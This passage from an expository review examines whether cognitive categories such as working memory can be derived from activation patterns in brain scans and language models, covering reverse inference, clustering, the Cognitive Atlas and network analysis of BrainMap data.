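# Data-driven cognitive ontologies from activation patterns in brains and language models

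## What is a cognitive ontology, and why look for one in activation data?

A cognitive ontology is an explicit list of mental functions, such as working memory or attention, together with their relations to one another and to the tasks that measure them. Psychologists and neuroscientists build these lists so that two laboratories can check whether they are studying the same thing, and so that computers can pool the results of thousands of experiments. Most entries come from psychology's existing vocabulary. Since about 2010, some researchers have also started from recorded patterns of brain activity. They use an algorithm to group the patterns, then compare the groups with the existing vocabulary. Others now do something similar with activity inside large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

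In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what exists, or of what a theory assumes to exist. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, use the information-science sense, in which an ontology is a formal description of the entities in a field and the relations between them. Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies*, bring the two senses closer by endorsing the principle that an ontology should list the kinds of thing that exist as far as current science can tell. Still, an information scientist can write down "attention", give it an identifier and link it to other entries without first proving that attention is a real part of the mind.

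### The Gene Ontology as the model case

Cognitive scientists who want an ontology usually point to the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do that biologists began around 1998. Its entries fall under three headings: what a gene's product does at the molecular level, where in the cell it does it, and which larger biological process it serves. Two of the main relations between entries are "is a" and "part of". "Is a" links a subtype to its broader type, as rough endoplasmic reticulum is a kind of endoplasmic reticulum, a membrane network inside the cell. "Part of" links a step to its pathway, or a component to the larger structure that contains it. Both relations run in only one direction. Because the relations are explicit, software can infer facts that nobody entered. In Poldrack and Yarkoni's example, endoplasmic reticulum is a kind of cytoplasmic part, so rough endoplasmic reticulum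 must be one too. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* explains that a taxonomy is a simpler case, in which the only links run from broader categories to narrower ones.

The biologists keep the list of functions apart from the evidence about particular genes. When a curator finds that a gene product performs some function, they record an "annotation", which links the two and includes the evidence. By July 2025 the database held 1,135,364 annotations with experimental support and the list had 39,906 terms, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025). The curators are constantly revising even this model case. Over about three years they added 768 terms and removed 4,173, many of them for being redundant, imprecise or hardly used.

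Experts wrote those terms, but biologists have also tried to build an ontology directly from data, and their attempts are the closest precedent for the work on brains and language models. Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues (2025), in *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations*, call the expert method "top-down" and the data-driven one "bottom-up". In the bottom-up method, an algorithm clusters genes that behave alike, and each cluster becomes a term. One attempt, *Identifying Candida albicans Gene Networks Involved in Pathogenicity*, used the activity of 5,698 genes of a disease-causing yeast across 130 samples. The algorithm produced 1,366 entities with 1,801 relations between them. These captured 70.6% of the Gene Ontology's terms for parts of the cell, but only 18.1% of its terms for biological processes and 20.9% of those for molecular functions.

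The yeast data recovered the parts well and the processes badly. This is a mixed sign for cognitive ontologies, because mental functions are surely more like processes, though an analogy between yeast genes and brain scans is weak evidence. Pitarch and colleagues raise a second problem that applies more directly. Clusters come without informative names, and they expect this to keep bottom-up ontologies out of widespread practical use.

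### Constructs and tasks

Working memory is a construct, an ability that psychologists can't observe directly and instead infer from how people perform. A task is what the participant does. In the N-back task, people watch a stream of items and report whether the current one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Researchers use this task to measure working memory, so it is easy to confuse the two. Poldrack and Yarkoni searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Using the phrase implies that the task isolates working memory. Psychologists have seriously questioned that assumption for the N-back task.

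They also disagree about what working memory is. Poldrack and Yarkoni collect four published definitions: the manipulation and use of information in short-term memory to guide behaviour, a process that keeps a limited amount of information active, a hypothetical system that gives ongoing thought access to the information it needs, and a capability to memorise, retrieve and use information for a short time. A process, a system and a capability are different sorts of entity, so where "working memory" belongs in an ontology depends on which definition is used. *We Need a Taxonomy of Working Memory* adds another sense, in which the term refers to a store. The psychologist Nelson Cowan counted nine definitions, which the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* (2016) summarises as ranging from passive storage to active processing. The problem is not limited to working memory. When Hastings and colleagues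 searched a repository of biomedical ontologies for "memory", they got more than 150 terms from 30 ontologies.

One good reply comes from Klaus Oberauer, a working-memory researcher, who argues in the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM? e pluribus unum* that definitions differ because theories differ, but researchers largely agree on which tasks and findings the theories have to explain. He took part in an exercise in which seventeen researchers with very different theories listed benchmark findings and rarely disagreed over whether a finding was about working memory. People who do well on one of the usual tasks also tend to do well on the others. But Oberauer says that working memory is in a better position than related concepts. Measures of "executive functions", the abilities people use to control their thinking, correlate only weakly and inconsistently, and studies had not found a single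 general factor behind "visual attention". If he is right, the rest of the vocabulary needs outside evidence even more than "working memory" does.

Researchers also use that vocabulary to describe language models. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sort the capabilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills, which they drew from textbooks and research on human cognition and expressly not from the models' architecture. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, propose ten cognitive faculties based on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) derives its ten components from a theory of human intelligence tests, and Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that they include working memory. Such lists are a reasonable starting point, but Fang and colleagues note that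 their procedure does not independently validate the dependencies they propose between capabilities. They add that a failure on a reasoning task could come from reasoning, memory, attention or poor coordination among them, which a test score alone can't distinguish.

Researchers look for cognitive categories in activation data because two tasks that share a function might be expected to produce similar patterns in the brain or the model, whatever psychologists call the tasks. Those patterns would be evidence about the categories that did not come from their definitions, and Poldrack and Yarkoni think such evidence should inform the revision of psychological theories. The evidence is only partly independent of the definitions, though, because somebody still has to choose the tasks.

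### Two tables of activation

Brain data and model data can both be arranged as a table of numbers, although the numbers are produced in very different ways. Each row is a task, a study or a piece of text. Each column is a location in the brain or a component of the model, and each cell holds the amount of activity there. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) places both kinds of data in a single framework.

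Most brain activation data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tracks the oxygen level of the blood in each. When neurons in a region work harder, they use more oxygen, but the blood supply normally rises by more than they need, which leaves the blood there richer in oxygen. The fMRI signal is therefore a response of the blood vessels to the energy that neurons use. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* stresses that it does not directly measure neurons firing. The signal is also too slow to separate most psychological processes, which take place within milliseconds, so an fMRI map blends everything that happened during the episode.

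Sometimes the signal even moves in the opposite direction to oxygen use. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic and other tasks, and estimated oxygen use separately from the usual signal. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. This can happen because the signal also depends on blood flow. By the standard model, if a region uses 23% more oxygen but its blood flow rises by only about 5%, the signal falls by 1.3%, which a researcher would read as less activity. Averaged over the regions where the signal rose, oxygen use rose too, but Epp and colleagues found the falls hard to trust. When researchers cluster brain maps, two maps can therefore look alike even though the underlying neurons did different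 things.

A single scan is also hard to interpret, because the brain is always doing something. Researchers therefore use contrasts, subtracting the activity in one condition from the activity in another that should differ in just one function. Suppose people watch pictures in one condition, and in the other watch the same pictures and press a button at each new one. The difference should isolate the activity involved in planning and executing the button press. But Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that people who have to press a button also look at the pictures differently, so the subtraction picks up a change in attention as well.

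The contrast, not the name of the task, determines what a row of the table measures. In *Apples and oranges*, the philosopher van Stee (2025) shows that studies with the same label can use different contrasts. In the Sternberg task, people memorise a short list and then say whether a test item was on it. One researcher may compare long lists with short ones, another may compare test items that match with items that don't, and both will file the result under "working memory". Conversely, studies of "working memory" and studies of "task switching" can use exactly the same contrast, and a database that sorts by label will keep them apart.

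Researchers can read every internal number in a language model exactly, for any text, without relying on an indirect signal such as blood flow. They can also change a number and see how the output changes. The difficulty is deciding what should count as a column. A model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs transform it. A single unit, or neuron, in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, because the network packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons. This makes neurons hard to use as columns, though they are the obvious candidates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this packing, called superposition, as a major obstacle to interpreting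 these systems.

Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, a particular mixture of many neurons, that tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to many neurons firing in concert. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second and smaller-purpose network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Take the activations at one layer as a vector $h$ with $D$ numbers. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer vector $z$ and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

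$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

The $W$s and $b$s are numbers the autoencoder learns, and $f$ and $g$ are simple fixed functions. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping nearly all the entries of $z$ at or near zero, so the autoencoder represents each piece of text as a combination of a few active features. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts share. They name the feature based on their own reading of the texts, so this step can reintroduce human labels.

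Whether features make better columns than neurons is an open question. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) used the *MIB* benchmark to test how well several methods find where a model stores a quantity it needs for a task. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes the belief that neurons are uninterpretable.

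A feature can also be strongly active on a text without affecting what the model writes next. Researchers measure influence with attribution scores, which estimate how much a component or connection contributes to the output on a given input. They can compute a component's score directly by replacing its activation with its value from another text and measuring how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component, so a common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients (the rates at which the output would change with each internal number).

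Attribution scores let researchers find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce a given behaviour. In the benchmark's original form, a component is an attention head, an MLP block or the input, and a connection carries the output of one component to another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes checking a circuit by ranking everything by attribution score, keeping the top few, interfering with the rest, and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one remains. A row of the table can hold either activations or attribution scores, and the two could easily give different groupings of the same tasks.

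### Grouping the rows

Once the table exists, an algorithm can group the rows by their numbers, ignoring the task names. The following example has four tasks and three columns of invented numbers.

| Task | Psychologists' label | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | memory | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | attention | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | memory | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| D | vision | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The best-known clustering method is k-means. The analyst first chooses k, the number of clusters. The algorithm picks k starting points, assigns each row to the nearest one, and moves each point to the average of the rows assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until no row changes cluster. Distance here is ordinary geometric distance, found by subtracting the two rows column by column, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A and B are 1.4 apart, C and D are 1.7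 apart, and every other pair is at least 12 apart. With k set to 2 and A and C as the starting points, B joins A, D joins C, and no row changes cluster after that. The clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}, so the two tasks that psychologists call "memory" are in different clusters.

The psychologists' label describes these numbers poorly. K-means scores a grouping by adding up the squared distance from each row to the average of its cluster, so a lower total means a better fit. With all four tasks in one cluster, the total is 156.75. Splitting them into {A, B} and {C, D} lowers it to 2.5, but splitting the memory tasks, {A, C}, from the others, {B, D}, lowers it only to 156.5.

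The smallest total can't be the criterion for choosing k, because adding clusters can always lower the total. Here, three clusters would lower it to 1, and four would lower it to zero, since each task would be its own cluster. Analysts often look for the point where further clusters stop helping much, which here is clearly 2. Real tables seldom have such a clear break, and two careful people can choose different values of k. The algorithm will also return k clusters from a table of random numbers, so a real study needs checks that this toy example doesn't.

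Factor analysis starts from the same table but allows for degrees. It looks for columns that rise and fall together and explains them by a small number of hidden quantities, or factors. In the toy table, columns 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.96, and column 3 runs almost exactly opposite to both. One factor therefore accounts for nearly all the variation, with A and B high on it and C and D low. Oberauer's evidence for working memory has this form, with people as the rows and their test scores as the columns. The method suits mental functions because most tasks draw on several of them, and a factor model can score a task on several factors, while k-means has to assign it to one cluster.

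In the toy result, tasks A and C are both labelled "memory" but produced very different patterns in the three columns, so anyone who pooled them would be averaging unlike things. This doesn't show that there are two mental functions here, or that memory isn't a single function. Perhaps A used spoken words, C used photographs, and column 3 responds to pictures, in which case the tasks were grouped by their materials rather than by mental function.

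The result also depends on which columns we measure. If we add two more, in which A and C each score 9 and B and D each score 0, the best two-way split becomes {A, C} against {B, D}. This puts the "memory" tasks back together, although the original numbers are unchanged.

To form an ontology, the two clusters would still need names and relations such as "is a" or "part of". Some methods, including the one in the yeast study, split large clusters into smaller ones, which yields a hierarchy. But a smaller cluster might represent either a kind of the larger cluster's function or a component of it, and a table of similarities doesn't show which.

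## What did Poldrack and Yarkoni propose, and what does the Cognitive Atlas record?

Psychologists have many names for mental functions and many ideas about how those functions are related, but for a long time nobody had collected them in one formal list. In 2016, Poldrack and Yarkoni proposed writing psychology's concepts down formally, linking each one to the experiments that are supposed to measure it, and then using large collections of brain data to find out which concepts need revising.

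Much of the case goes back to Poldrack's *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* (2010), which argues that the usual methods of brain imaging may be fundamentally unable to find selective associations, and that researchers need a formal ontology to look for them. An association between a mental function and a brain region is selective if the function reliably activates the region and most other functions don't. In *Cognitive neuroscience 2.0* (2010), Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues give the example of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Pooled results show that disgust activates it at least as much as fear does, so its association with fear isn't selective, even though some neuroscientists treat amygdala activity as a marker of fear.

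This mistake is easy to make with small studies. Yarkoni and colleagues point out that a typical experiment of the time scanned 15 to 20 people and applied a strict statistical threshold, so it could detect only very large effects. A map with a single bright spot may therefore come from a task that engaged many regions, most of them too weakly to detect.

### What subtraction can't show

The reasoning behind contrasts, usually credited to the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders, depends on pure insertion, the assumption that a researcher can add one processing step to a task without changing the others. Poldrack and Yarkoni think this assumption is false in many cases, perhaps most. In a typical failure, adding the button press also changes how people look at the pictures.

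Some experiments make an existing step harder instead of adding one, for instance by giving people two, four or six letters to remember. These need a similar assumption, that only the memory load changes between levels. But as the list grows, some people realise they can't do the task and get upset. Regions involved in emotion and motivation may then become more active along with the regions that hold the letters in memory.

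Suppose somebody solved all of this and invented a pure working-memory task that always activated the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the front of the brain. Poldrack and Yarkoni argue that we still wouldn't know what that region does. The experiment would show that using working memory is enough to activate it, but not that someone whose lateral prefrontal cortex is active must be using working memory, because other processes might activate it too.

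The same problem affects behavioural data. People respond more slowly when they have more items to hold in memory, so a psychologist might take slow responses as a sign of memory load. But people also respond more slowly when the pictures on the screen are smaller, and nobody would attribute that to memory. The first interpretation seems reasonable only because we already know what kind of task it was.

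Duration is another confound, because the fMRI signal adds up over time. A region that works for longer will usually look more active, whatever it is doing. Frontal regions are consistently more active on trials where people respond slowly, but this could be only because those trials last longer. Brain maps of two tasks could therefore cluster together mainly because both tasks are slow.

### Reverse inference in numbers

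Researchers often infer mental functions from brain activity. Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) describes a study in which people could punish others who had cheated them in an economic game. The dorsal striatum became active when they punished the cheats effectively. Other studies had found activity there during reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum in rats suckling their pups than in rats on cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack adds that nearly all imaging papers, including his own, contain this kind of inference.

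This is reverse inference. As deductive logic it is a fallacy, like concluding from a wet street that it must have rained. But a wet street is still some evidence of rain, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence:

$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A)}$$

Here $M$ means that the person is using a particular mental function and $A$ means that a particular region is active. $P(M)$ is the prior, the probability we give to $M$ before seeing the scan. $P(A \mid M)$ is how often the function activates the region, and $P(A)$ is how often the region is active overall. If a region is active during nearly everything a person does, $P(A)$ is almost as large as $P(A \mid M)$, and seeing activity there hardly changes the probability of $M$.

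Poldrack worked through a real case using BrainMap, a hand-curated database of where published studies found brain activity. He counted how many of its 3,222 experimental comparisons reported activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe traditionally associated with language.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
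| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). Suppose that before seeing the scan we think a person is equally likely to be using language or not. $P(A)$ is then the average of the two percentages, 13.8%, and the rule gives

$$P(\text{language} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.138} \approx 0.69$$

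Activity in the brain's best-known language region raises the probability that language is involved from 50% to 69%, or from odds of 1:1 to about 2.3:1. The factor by which evidence multiplies the odds is called the Bayes factor. Here it is about 2.3, and statisticians conventionally regard anything from 1 to 3 as weak evidence.

A prior of 50% is also generous. Researchers tend to use reverse inference for functions they didn't set out to manipulate, where the prior should be lower. If the prior is 10%, the same activity raises the probability to only 20%.

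The Bayes factor is higher for smaller regions, rising to 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and falling to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. But people who refer to "Broca's area" often mean a region about as big as a 28-millimetre cube, so their evidence is towards the weak end of this range.

The counts depend on which experiments scientists chose to run and BrainMap's curators chose to enter, and these may not be representative. They also depend on how somebody decided which comparisons involve language. Language is a very broad category, and a narrower one such as syntax would give different numbers. Bayes' rule measures how strongly activity supports a category we already have, but it can't be used to check whether the category is sensible. Poldrack concluded that powerful reverse inference would have to wait for a detailed cognitive ontology, probably built by a consortium like the one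 behind the Gene Ontology.

### What large databases add

Poldrack and Yarkoni think reverse inference is possible, but that it usually fails because no single study can include enough different tasks to show that a region responds to one function and not to dozens of others. A database of thousands of studies can come much closer.

Their main example is the anterior insula, the front part of a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain. Studies have linked it to pain, awareness of one's own body, noticing errors, sustained attention and the processing of speech sounds. A conventional meta-analysis pools many studies of one function. One meta-analysis can confirm that pain activates the anterior insula, and another that working memory does, but neither reveals what the region is for.

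Yarkoni and others built Neurosynth to compare all the functions at once. The software automatically extracts the words and the reported locations of activity from published papers. By 2015 it covered more than 10,000 studies and 360,000 locations. It makes many errors about individual papers and can't reliably distinguish increases in activity from decreases, but the hope is that the large number of papers makes up for this. When Luke Chang and colleagues used it to study the insula, they found that nearly every kind of task activated the front part, but activity there was most strongly associated with switching between tasks and holding back a response.

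Poldrack and Yarkoni interpret this as a sign that the region does something basic that all goal-directed thinking requires. That seems plausible, and the separate studies could not have shown it. But Neurosynth associates locations with the words that authors use, so if authors use "inhibition" for several different things, it will find the average location of all of them.

Hand-made databases don't fully solve this problem, because their curators mostly describe tasks. An entry might record that people did an N-back task with pictures of faces, but not whether they kept the faces actively in mind, silently rehearsed names for them, or just noticed which ones looked familiar. The 2016 review also covers methods that extract topics from the text of papers or predict from a scan which task a person was doing, and the lack of detailed psychological labels is a problem for much of that work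 too.

### Neither the brain first nor psychology first

Poldrack and Yarkoni reject the idea of ignoring psychology's vocabulary, finding the brain's functional units by statistics alone, and calling those the parts of the mind. They are almost certain that the units that describe brain activity most compactly won't match the units that describe thought most usefully. For example, they consider it extremely unlikely that any one region, cluster or network corresponds neatly to working memory, just as no one expects to find a single gene for it.

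Poldrack later had a second reason for doubt. In a 2020 podcast interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 092 Russ Poldrack*), he describes giving more than 500 people a ten-hour set of tests and questionnaires related to self-control, then using factor analysis to look for structure in their answers. The hardest part was deciding how many factors there were, because different statistical criteria gave different numbers. The larger sets of factors mostly subdivided the smaller ones, so the choice didn't change the overall picture much. But the experience made him "a lot less enthusiastic" about using data alone to find the mind's natural divisions.

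Poldrack and Yarkoni argue that starting from psychology and looking for each concept in the brain isn't much better, because it faces the problem of reverse inference and psychologists don't agree on what the concepts mean. They quote Walter Mischel's remark that his colleagues treat theories like toothbrushes, because nobody wants to use anyone else's. It is also hard to find cases where a decisive experiment made psychologists give up a theory.

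In the Brain Inspired interview, Poldrack illustrates the point with the phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull and divided the mind into faculties such as "suavity". He is sure that if they had owned an fMRI scanner, they would have found activity for their faculties, since nearly anything people do in a scanner activates something. This much seems right to me, and it means that finding a brain region for a concept is poor evidence that the concept is a good one.

 

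Poldrack and Yarkoni therefore want evidence to flow both ways between psychology and biology, and they illustrate how biology could count with a hypothetical example. Suppose one psychological model has a single free parameter (a number adjusted to fit the data) and captures 92% of the variation in some behaviour, while a rival has eight and captures 93%. By the usual reasoning the first model is better, because the seven extra parameters add only one percentage point. But if each of the eight parameters matches a well-defined biological variable, while the single parameter correlates vaguely with activity all over the brain, they think the eight-parameter model is probably more useful to science.

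In this example, the statistical choice between the models depends on the amount of data. With more than about 300 observations, the eight-parameter model would score better on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises extra parameters, even without biological evidence. With fewer, the choice depends on how much one values a clean match to the brain, and Poldrack and Yarkoni accept that researchers with different goals will choose differently.

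They also accept that a good biological replacement may not exist. The only replacement for "working memory" may be a list of separate mechanisms too long to use in practice. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point against reductionism in 1974, arguing that even if a lower-level description could replace a higher-level one, it might not be more useful. Poldrack and Yarkoni say they know of no algorithm that can distinguish a concept that is no longer useful from one that is still useful but has no biological substitute, so researchers will have to decide case by case.

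This is a large concession, because if almost no high-level concept maps cleanly onto the brain, a poor match is little reason to drop any particular one. To justify dropping a concept, somebody first has to propose a specific alternative that does better.

### What goes into an entry

The Cognitive Atlas is a website, partly inspired by Wikipedia, where researchers define mental concepts and tasks and state how they are related. It is meant to give psychologists something like the public databases biologists use, where a reader can look up the protein DARPP-32 by its number and confirm that another paper's "protein phosphatase 1 regulatory subunit 1B" is the same thing. Poldrack told the Brain Inspired podcast that there was "a subversive agenda" behind the Atlas. He was fairly sure that much of psychology's inherited vocabulary was wrong, and wanted to write it all down precisely so that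 he could work out how to break it.

The Atlas lists constructs, which it calls concepts, separately from tasks. It describes each task by its conditions, contrasts and indicators. The table shows these for an example from Poldrack and Yarkoni, a version of the Sternberg task with words, letters or digits.

| Part of the entry | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | An unobservable process or structure | Phonological store |
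| Task | What the participant does | Memorise some items, then say whether a test item was among them |
| Condition | One version of the task | Items that sound alike; items that sound different |
| Contrast | A comparison between conditions | Alike versus different |
| Indicator | What the researcher records | Response time, accuracy |

Concepts connect through relations such as "is a" and "part of", which the Gene Ontology also uses. Yarkoni and colleagues list others, including one for synonyms and one for processes that precede others in time. A separate family tree records which tasks descend from others.

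A relation called "measured by" connects the two halves, linking each concept to a contrast rather than to a whole task. In the Sternberg task, comparing items that sound alike with items that sound different might measure the phonological store. Comparing matching with non-matching test items might measure something about how people reach a decision. A single link to the whole task would hide this difference, which is the problem van Stee described.

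Even specialists find this distinction hard to maintain. Hastings and colleagues, who include Poldrack, illustrate the Atlas with the statement that the "pattern comparison task" measures "processing capacity", without mentioning a contrast. They may have been abbreviating, but the Atlas was meant to discourage this shortcut.

Because the Atlas describes tasks abstractly, it leaves out much of what participants saw and did. A companion project, the Cognitive Paradigm Ontology, describes the stimuli, instructions and responses in detail. Hastings and colleagues explain that these descriptions let researchers group experiments by their objective similarities, regardless of whether the original authors thought they were studying memory or attention. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* used its terms to label almost 7,000 brain maps from 30 studies. These labels involve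 less theory than "working memory" does, so they also don't identify the mental process involved. Poldrack and Yarkoni hoped that the two ontologies could eventually be linked, so that a researcher could trace a mental process to the details of an experiment.

### Baddeley's theory in the Atlas

The psychologist Alan Baddeley divided working memory into a central executive, which controls attention, and two subordinate systems. The phonological loop handles speech sounds, and the visuospatial sketchpad handles images and locations. The loop contains a store, where sounds fade within seconds, and a rehearsal process that refreshes them, much as people repeat a phone number under their breath.

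Poldrack and Yarkoni turn this into a network of nine concepts. Phonological and visuospatial working memory are both kinds of working memory, so each has an "is a" link to it. Components have "part of" links, such as the one from the phonological store to the phonological loop. Each concept can also have a definition and a reference. For example, the entry for phonological working memory defines it as a system for temporarily storing linguistic information and cites Baddeley's 1992 paper.

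The next step is to connect the theory to an experiment. If the store holds items by their sound, people should confuse items that sound alike, such as B, V and G, more often than items that don't, such as B, K and R, and so remember them less well. The Atlas can record the two sets as conditions, the comparison between them as a contrast, and the store as the concept that the contrast measures. Software could use the "part of" links to infer that the experiment concerns a component of working memory, without concluding that it measures working memory as a whole.

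Writing the theory down like this exposes choices that prose can hide. Poldrack and Yarkoni say in one passage that the sound-alike contrast measures the store, and in another that it might measure the whole loop. Both could be true, but someone entering the link has to pick one or add both. Their diagram also includes the episodic buffer, which combines information from different sources. The caption presents the diagram as Baddeley's 1992 theory, but he added the buffer only in 2000. An ontology of psychology has to keep track of different versions of a theory as well as rival theories.

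Poldrack and Yarkoni hoped that software would eventually use these links to settle some disputes. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether the episodic buffer is a central part of working memory. Each could submit a list of the tasks they count as working-memory tasks. If the lists differ but the researchers agree about everything else, they disagree only about how broadly to use the label. Poldrack and Yarkoni suspect the same is true of the long argument over whether the essence of extraversion is sociability, good mood or sensitivity to reward, which they compare to asking whether aquamarine is really blue or green.

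Other disputes are about facts, and the ontology could help researchers decide what to test. Psychologists disagree about how people stop themselves from making a habitual response. Some think the brain actively inhibits it, and others think the competing response just wins. The two theories predict different patterns of similarity across many tasks, in both behaviour and brain activity. With enough well-labelled data, researchers could check which prediction fits better. This is probably the strongest argument for combining an ontology with activation data, because researchers would be using the data to test a disagreement stated in advance.

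### Size, upkeep and the cost of labelling

In 2011 the Cognitive Atlas had 708 concepts and 196 tasks, with fewer than 900 relations. By 2022 it had more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks, according to *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*. The Atlas is still far smaller than the Gene Ontology.

Poldrack leads the Cognitive Atlas from Stanford. Its website lists a grant from the US National Science Foundation and an earlier one from the National Institute of Mental Health. Anyone with an account can contribute, and contributors who disagree with a definition or relation can record their objection beside it. If a term turns out to have two incompatible meanings, editors can split it into separate entries, as they did with "behavioral inhibition". This process suits a field without a consensus, but it also means that a concept's inclusion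 in the Atlas is not evidence that the concept is sound.

Labelling brain data with these concepts takes a lot of work. In the Brain Inspired interview, Poldrack says his group went through a dataset of more than 40 task conditions and wrote down which functions each comparison required. They sometimes spent an hour or two arguing about a single task. At an hour per task, labelling the Atlas's 700 tasks would take a group more than four months of full-time meetings. Poldrack recalls that authors in the 1990s often published a chart of the functions they thought each subtraction isolated, and says they have largely stopped.

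The group trained a model to predict brain activity from those labels, then tested it on tasks left out of its training. Poldrack had expected the vocabulary to be quite bad, but the model did "pretty well". This is some of the better evidence for psychology's categories, but forty tasks cover only a small part of mental life. Labels for obvious things like vision and hand movement could also account for much of the success, even if the labels for memory and control were poor.

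*Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* automated the labelling in a simpler way. It started from 54,000 brain maps that researchers had uploaded to a public archive, NeuroVault, and searched their descriptions for exact matches to Atlas concepts. A computer can do this in minutes, where Poldrack's group would need years. But the search can find only what the uploader wrote, so if somebody described an N-back study as "working memory", the label repeats the assumption that the task measures working memory.

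### The Atlas as a word list

Many researchers use the Atlas only for its vocabulary. *The Experiment Factory* (2016), a collection of ready-made online experiments, uses it as an index, so someone interested in "risk seeking" can find experiments that are supposed to measure it. This use stays close to the Atlas's original purpose because it relies on the links between concepts and tasks.

Brain-imaging studies more often use the Atlas's terms without the links it records between them. Neurosynth has maps for 1,334 terms, many of which aren't mental functions. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* (2025) compared patterns of blood flow with only the 124 terms that also appear in the Atlas. The stated reason was to avoid selection bias. This method stops researchers from picking terms that suit their hypothesis, but it can't remove any bias in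 the Atlas itself.

Luppi, Singleton and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories to transitions between cognitive topographies*, used 123 terms in the same way. They simulated how much input the brain would need to move from one term's pattern to another's, and found that patterns for language and memory were especially hard to reach. Their list included both "attention" and terms for specific kinds of attention. To check whether such overlaps mattered, they kept only the most general term in each family, and the ranking of the patterns didn't change.

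That check addresses duplication, but not what the maps represent. A Neurosynth map shows where studies that use a word report activity more often than studies that don't, so, as Luppi and colleagues note, it isn't strictly a map of activation. The Atlas ties "working memory" to particular contrasts so that nobody has to rely on how authors use the phrase, but matching its words to Neurosynth brings that reliance back.

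*Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity and a Large-Scale Meta-Analysis* (2020) objects that existing cognitive ontologies are too conceptual and not empirical enough, because most of their relations rest on psychologists' common sense. This is a fair description of the Atlas, but Poldrack set out to record what psychologists believe so that data could correct it. The objection is stronger against studies that treat those beliefs as correct and judge patterns of brain activity by how well they match them.

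## How have mental functions been inferred from patterns in brain imaging?

Researchers have looked for mental functions in brain scans in three main ways. Some first divide the brain's activity into networks, then ask which tasks use each one. Others sort the words of published articles into groups and look for the brain regions associated with each group. A third group trains a program to identify what a person was doing from a scan, then studies which tasks it misidentifies as one another. Psychologists' categories enter at a different step in each method, which affects what the results could reveal about those categories.

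### Networks first, names afterwards

Smith, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest*, took 7,342 results from BrainMap, the database Poldrack used for his calculation about Broca's area. The results came from more than 1,600 articles and covered nearly 30,000 people. BrainMap keeps only the coordinates of each result's peaks, so the researchers rebuilt a rough map of each result by putting a blurred spot at every peak.

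They then ran independent component analysis (ICA). The usual illustration is a room where two people are talking and two microphones each record a mixture of the voices. ICA recovers the separate voices from the mixtures. Here the mixtures are brain maps, and ICA recovers a smaller set of networks that combine to produce them:

$$x_i(v) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_{ik}\, s_k(v)$$

In this formula, $x_i(v)$ is the activity in map $i$ at location $v$, $s_k(v)$ is the strength of network $k$ at that location, and $a_{ik}$ is the weight of network $k$ in map $i$. The algorithm estimates both the networks and the weights. Many combinations would fit equally well, so it chooses the one where the networks are as independent as possible, meaning that knowing a location's value in one network helps little in predicting its value in another. ICA allows a location to belong to several networks and an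 experiment to involve several networks, as do the factor models that other researchers have since fitted to whole-brain scans.

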